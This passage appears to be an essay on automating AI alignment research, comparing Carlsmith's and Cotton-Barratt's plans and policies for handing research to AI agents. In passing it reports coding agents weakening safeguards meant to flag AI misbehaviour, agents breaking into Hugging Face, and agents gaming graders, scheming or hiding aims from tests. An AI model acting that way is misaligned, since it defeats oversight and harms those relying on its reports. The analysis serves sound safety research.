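Google DeepMind's account is more cautious. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated parts of it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI did at least about three-quarters of the work on 91% of code changes in September, up from 44% in April, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. At the end of November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement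 (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs without people.

The two statements are compatible. Suppose AI doubles the amount of research a company can do, but each improvement now takes twice as much research as before. Progress would continue at the old rate, but without AI it would have halved. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after Google had released three more Gemini 4 models. Neither company describes a system that has taken over deciding what to work on.

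### Carlsmith's plan

Carlsmith proposes aiming for an AI system that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an *alignment MVP*, after the business term "minimum viable product". People could let the research run without approving each step, but still check the results as they appear and intervene when they find a problem, so building an alignment MVP does not require a complete hand-off.

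Carlsmith expects AI systems to become capable enough to take over alignment research. He argues that a system able to escape human control would probably also be able to do top-level alignment research, since it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. He seems too optimistic about the order in which these abilities will appear. A system could do great damage through skill at hacking and deception while its research judgement was still poor, and it could put off solving its own alignment problem until later.

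For most of his essay he assumes that the ability exists and asks how developers could fail to get good work out of it. Nobody might do the tedious work of building the right tools and training for the task. People might also be unable to evaluate the results, in which case an agent may learn to cheat the grading, or reviewers may not know what to make of its output.

Carlsmith points out that people evaluate research partly by looking at who produced it and how. If a trusted colleague reports a surprising result, a researcher can usually assume the colleague was trying to find the truth and only look for honest mistakes. This is harder to assume about an AI agent, and a reviewer who can't assume it has to check much more of the work itself. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes.

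How well reviewers can evaluate research depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith thinks work that only has to raise a number is the easiest to evaluate. He puts empirical alignment research next, along with ordinary science, where people have a good record of telling sound results from unsound ones. Conceptual research is harder because people can test it only by thinking about it, which he considers a weak test.

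He therefore wants developers to automate empirical research first and use it to make conceptual research easier to evaluate. Automated researchers could run very large numbers of experiments on AI-assisted review methods, how training carries over to new situations, models' internal workings, and ways to detect *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. If AI-assisted reviewers reliably found already known errors in arguments, developers would have more reason to trust them on new arguments.

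This would help with errors that resemble the known ones, but less with a mistaken idea of what alignment requires, because nobody would know to include that mistake in the test. Carlsmith accepts that conceptual research may be much harder to automate, and that the plan could fail for lack of time, computing power or staff. Even unlimited research at the level of the best human experts might not be enough. In that case, he thinks people should either not build superintelligence or try to enhance human researchers first, for example through *whole brain emulation* (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer). Automated research could still help by producing evidence that the problem is that hard.

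### Where to put the effort

Carlsmith is mostly concerned with the order in which developers automate the work. Cotton-Barratt asks where extra effort would make the most difference, and concludes that automating empirical alignment research is not a priority, because running alignment experiments takes much the same skills as running experiments to make AI more capable. Companies are already working hard to automate capabilities experiments, and on this view that work will also automate most alignment experiments.

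The August 2026 study of alignment failures supports this because its agents ran on a general model, but people had prepared the benchmarks and checks. Cotton-Barratt thinks cheap experiments make this kind of preparation more valuable, especially better defining what the agents should measure or try to improve.

He also thinks it would probably be good to speed up the automation of conceptual research, though he warns that this could contribute to dangerous technologies. Developers could collect examples of good conceptual work for training, extract more information from past discussions, or build benchmarks for others to improve on. With a good benchmark, companies could use their usual methods of raising scores to improve conceptual reasoning. As is common with these methods, though, a model could learn to please the benchmark's graders without learning to reason better.

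Cotton-Barratt's third kind of work, engineering, could also use a lot of AI labour. Agents could inspect a model's training data and practice tasks, or watch the model during training. In the most ambitious version, a model that already cared enough about being aligned would help decide how its own training should change it. He compares this to meditation, and the alternative to a person operating on their own brain. This version depends on the model being honest and well-meaning enough at the start, and developers would find that hard to confirm.

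Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt can both be right if empirical automation arrives early. If it doesn't, Cotton-Barratt's advice is riskier. Carlsmith argues that AI systems are usually much better at tasks that developers have worked hard to make them good at, and a company in a hurry might build excellent tools for capabilities research and leave its alignment researchers to adapt them.

### Three policies for handover

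The three views lead to different policies.

| | General ability is enough | Expertise has to accumulate | Feedback matters most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who should choose problems | The most capable general model, once its choices match the best researchers' | Experienced researchers, until agents have a good record in that area | Agents where a reliable check exists, people elsewhere |
| What to train or measure first | Whether taste improves from one general model to the next | Practice on complete projects, with records of how researchers made decisions | How often existing checks accept bad work |
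| What would justify handover | A model with no special training chooses alignment projects as well as the best researchers | The agent correctly predicts the results of many recent projects | The checks have low error rates and do not all make the same mistakes |
| Likely failure | Developers mistake high scores in other fields for good judgement | The agent's experience is out of date, or it gets enough experience too late | Scores rise while errors that no check detects build up |

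#### If general ability is enough

On this view, developers should mostly wait for better models and keep testing them. Suppose a company spends nine months preparing special training in research taste. If the taste of general models doubles every three months, it will be eight times as good by the time the training is ready. If it doubles every 15 months, it will be only about 1.5 times as good, and the special training may well have been worth the effort.

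The company should avoid training its models on the tests it uses to measure taste, because a rising score would then no longer show that taste comes with general ability. So far, results have differed by test. Newer models have done steadily better on the Conceptual Reasoning Index but hardly any better on TASTE.

A company could also test this view by giving a model control of, say, a tenth of its alignment computing budget and comparing the results with those of its researchers' projects. The comparison would be informative for projects with clear results, but for the rest, the researchers would have to judge whether the model's projects had been worth doing, and they might mark down good choices they disagreed with.

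#### If expertise has to accumulate

On this view, agents should start as apprentices. They would work on complete projects, write down a prediction before seeing each result, and learn from their errors. Companies would record the ideas their researchers rejected as well as those they pursued. They would also hand over one area of research at a time, because a good record in training models to resist jailbreaks is weak evidence of good judgement in detecting hidden aims.

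Building such a record takes many projects. Suppose an agent picks the better of two projects 70% of the time, and a company wants to show that its rate is above 60%. To have an 80% chance of showing this, the company would need about 180 independent pairs and would have to carry out both projects in each. If each project took one person four months, the 360 projects would take 120 person-years. Agents could finish 360 small experiments in days, so this policy is practical for short empirical work but close to impossible for long conceptual projects.

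The results of a slow test might also be out of date by the time a company finished it. Sourbut expects taste to lose value quickly as AI changes, and the accumulation view implies that an agent needs recent experience with the kind of model it is studying. A new and very different generation of models would be a reason to return some decisions to people, although people's experience would be out of date too.

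The accumulation view also gives companies a reason to keep training people. New researchers usually develop judgement on small, well-defined projects, which are the first that agents can take over. If companies stop giving these projects to people, they may have few experienced researchers left to judge the agents' more ambitious work.

#### If feedback matters most

On this view, companies can hand over different parts of alignment research at different times. They could already let agents search for better training methods wherever they have several good tests and keep some hidden from the agents. But they should not let agents decide what counts as safe, however capable the agents are, until there is a way to tell when those decisions are wrong.

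The first step is therefore to measure how often the tests miss flawed models. Researchers could deliberately train models to have hidden flaws and see how many pass. If a test caught all 20 flawed models they tried, they could be 95% confident only that it misses no more than 14% of such models. To bring that limit below 1%, the test would need to catch about 300 in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to flaws like the ones they had planted. A model that developed its own aims during training might hide them in a way that nobody had thought to imitate.

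Human reviewers can fail this kind of test too. If they miss a third of known errors in papers by human colleagues, a company has little reason to require their approval for every paper an agent writes. It might get better results by combining them with several different AI systems. The feedback view therefore doesn't always favour people over AI, and a company that followed it might hand over some checking to AI before it handed over much research.

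### Whether capabilities research will be automated first

Cotton-Barratt expects AI to automate empirical work before it can do the other kinds well. If so, companies could automate most capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, while alignment research still depended on human judgement. Suppose people need two years to answer a conceptual question about how to recognise a safe model. If AI triples the speed of capabilities research but doesn't help with that question, then by the time people answer it, models will have advanced as much as they would have in six years at the old rate.

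Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capabilities research also involves work that is hard to evaluate. Researchers have to decide which early results are worth a full-scale training run, and they may not find out for months whether they were right. If AI systems cannot learn to make such judgments, capabilities research will slow down too. Companies in many industries would also profit from solving this problem, so they will work hard on it, and alignment researchers could use what they learn.

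He gives three reasons why this is only partly reassuring. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment. Methods for evaluating research across science might arrive only after AI has begun improving itself very quickly, which would leave little time for alignment and make scheming more likely. Some alignment research may also be harder to evaluate than almost anything in capabilities research.

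The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the worry, since models did much better on TasteVal's AI development problems than on TASTE's alignment proposals. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the two tests measured different skills and the best TasteVal model is newer than any model with a published TASTE score. But agents doing capabilities research can learn from a model's score even if it comes late, and no such score exists for the safety of a superintelligence.

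Companies could reduce the gap by moving people and computing power into alignment. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's count of its researchers' contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracks. This was partly because of new hires and transfers, and partly because of the company's response to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI still said in September that it could not assume safety would keep pace with capabilities.

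AI companies could also slow down capabilities research. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But restricting one model may just shift the work to others. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power it used to train and experiment with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI found that increased use by its other models made up for about 85% of the fall. A company that slows down to give its alignment researchers time could use some of the idle chips to run the experiments in Carlsmith's plan.
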